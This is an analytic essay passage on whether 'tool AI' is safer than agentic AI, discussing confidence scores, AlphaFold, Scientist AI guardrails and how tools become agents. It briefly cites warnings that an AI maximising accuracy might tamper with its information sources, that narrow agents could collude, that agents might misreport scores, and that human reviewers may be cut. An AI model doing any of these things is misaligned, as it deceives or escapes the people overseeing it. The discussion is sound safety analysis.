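Wentworth argues that powerful AI is most valuable for problems too complicated for people to solve, and on those problems people don't know which safety questions to ask. Publishing information is also irreversible. For both reasons, a tool's safety shouldn't depend on each user asking the right questions. Wentworth compares this to a table saw. If the designers add a brake that stops the blade when it touches skin, they have to get it right once, but without the brake every user has to be careful every time. Even if users overlooked a vital question only 1% of the time, the chance of at least one oversight in 500 independent uses would be over 99%.

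Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that nothing is inherently safe, and that a knife is a tool but nobody would give one to a baby. The usual argument for tool AI claims only that a tool doesn't optimise for anything and so won't work against people. If that is right, tools avoid one important class of risk, though they can cause harm in other ways.

Shah also doubted that accidents are bound to keep happening. Accident rates have probably fallen over the last few centuries as people learned how accidents happen, and programmers already use software to find errors they would otherwise miss. If the chance of a disaster were 1% this year and halved every decade, the expected number of disasters over all future time would be about 0.15. If it stayed at 1% a year, we should expect one disaster per century on average.

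Shah's first point seems right, and it defines what advocates of tool AI can claim. The second works better for hazards that small accidents would reveal. The fusion plans might cause no accident until somebody built a bomb, and by then it would be too late to withdraw them.

Milder versions of this hazard are common in drug research. A chemist may correctly predict that a molecule binds its target, but the molecule may also bind a protein that keeps the heart beating regularly. Laboratories routinely test for this, so the chemist doesn't have to think to check for it, whereas the fusion user had no such routine test.

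Karnofsky's tool would offer some protection because it reports an action's likely consequences without the user having to ask. But it would need to have information about the dangerous consequence and include it in the summary, which a narrow tool usually can't do. A program that simulates hot plasma might predict the generator's output perfectly and have no information about bombs. The narrow focus that makes hostile goals unlikely also prevents the tool from identifying dangers outside its subject.

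Scientist AI's guardrail is better suited to this problem because it would check the risk of releasing each answer. It would still depend on how its designers describe harm. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues call choosing that description a very difficult question and don't try to settle it.

### Whether tools turn into agents

The writer Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that tools tend to become agents, even if many people would prefer tools. Having a person approve every step is slow and expensive, so companies whose AI acts by itself will tend to outcompete those whose AI only gives advice. Acting can also make an AI more capable, because an agent can choose which data to collect, which experiments to run, and how to use its computing time.

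Some later developments fit this argument. LawZero says its current research includes agentic extensions of its Predictor. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik (2026) wants AI to review hypotheses continuously as experimental results arrive, although scientists would still choose the experiments. The 2025 paper on Scientist AI acknowledges that a user could turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to reach some goal and having other software carry out the answers.

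AlphaFold itself still takes no actions five years after its release, but general agents now call narrow tools like it and act on the results. A tool can therefore become part of an agent without changing.

Software can act automatically on a confidence score without being an agent. Crystallography software that removes the low-confidence parts of an AlphaFold prediction responds to the score in one fixed way, as a thermostat responds to temperature. It has no goal, and nothing that happens afterwards changes AlphaFold.

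Choosing experiments by uncertainty is a larger step, because the results go back into training. If a scientist sets the rule and runs it once, as with the tungsten potential, the system has very little room to act. If developers instead ran the loop continuously and kept whichever version made the fewest errors, a system could do well by choosing experiments with easily predictable results. In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues warn that an AI that tries to maximise its long-term accuracy has a reason to make the world more predictable, and that an AI that designs experiments might tamper with the source of its information. The risk therefore depends on whether anyone rewards the system for what happens after it acts, not on whether a program reads the score.

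Better scores would also increase the pressure that Gwern describes. A laboratory that spends ten minutes reviewing each of 10,000 predictions needs nearly 1,700 hours, and the fewer errors this catches, the stronger the reason to remove the reviewer. But the reviewer may be the only person who could notice misuse or a dangerous side effect. Better scores could therefore reduce the risk from wrong predictions while leaving people more exposed to these other hazards. This effect hasn't been measured, and a regulator or employer could require the reviewer to stay.

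### If scores fail, and if they work

Someone who supports tool AI because they fear losing control of agents could accept every negative result about confidence scores and keep their position. If the scores turned out to be useless, users of narrow tools would need outside checks for every important answer, and the claim that the tools flag their own errors would be false. Even then, a structure predictor would have no hostile goals. When AlphaFold 3 leaves ATP in a pocket that can't hold it, the model is wrong, but it isn't trying to achieve anything.

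Even perfect uncertainty scores wouldn't show that tools are safe, because misuse and unforeseen consequences would remain. They also wouldn't show that tools are safer than agents, because an agent that calls AlphaFold receives the same scores. The scores would favour using the tool directly only if agents often lost or misreported them.

The versions of the argument therefore depend on self-reported uncertainty to very different degrees:

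| Version | Main safeguard | Does it depend on self-reported uncertainty? |
|---|---|---|
| The six-premise argument | The tool's confidence score | Yes |
| Karnofsky | A person decides what to do | Partly, if the person can't check the advice in another way |
| Drexler | Limited tasks and independent checks | No |
| Marcus | Narrow limits on what a system does | No |
| Tegmark | A guarantee of control before release | Only if the guarantee relies on the model's own estimates |
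| Scientist AI, as a predictor without goals | Training that never rewards real-world effects | Not directly |
| Scientist AI, as a guardrail | An estimated probability of harm | Yes |

The versions marked "no" need other kinds of evidence. Drexler's version depends on whether services actually check one another, and services trained on the same data may share mistakes. Marcus's version depends on whether narrowness itself makes systems behave well. AlphaFold has no incentive to mislead, but that comes from its training. Bengio and colleagues think narrow agents might be safe enough to use if their abilities are limited, but warn that several of them could collude.

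Karnofsky's version of the case for tool AI depends on what the tool is for. A driver soon finds out if a route is bad, so the tool doesn't need to estimate its own accuracy. But a biologist with a predicted structure that nobody has measured has little besides that estimate to judge it by.

The two parts of Scientist AI could also succeed or fail separately. If the training works but the harm estimates are poor, the predictor would have no goals but would still approve another agent's dangerous actions. *AI Safety* recommends surrounding the predictor with independent verification and operational controls, which would give people a chance to catch some of the actions it wrongly approves.
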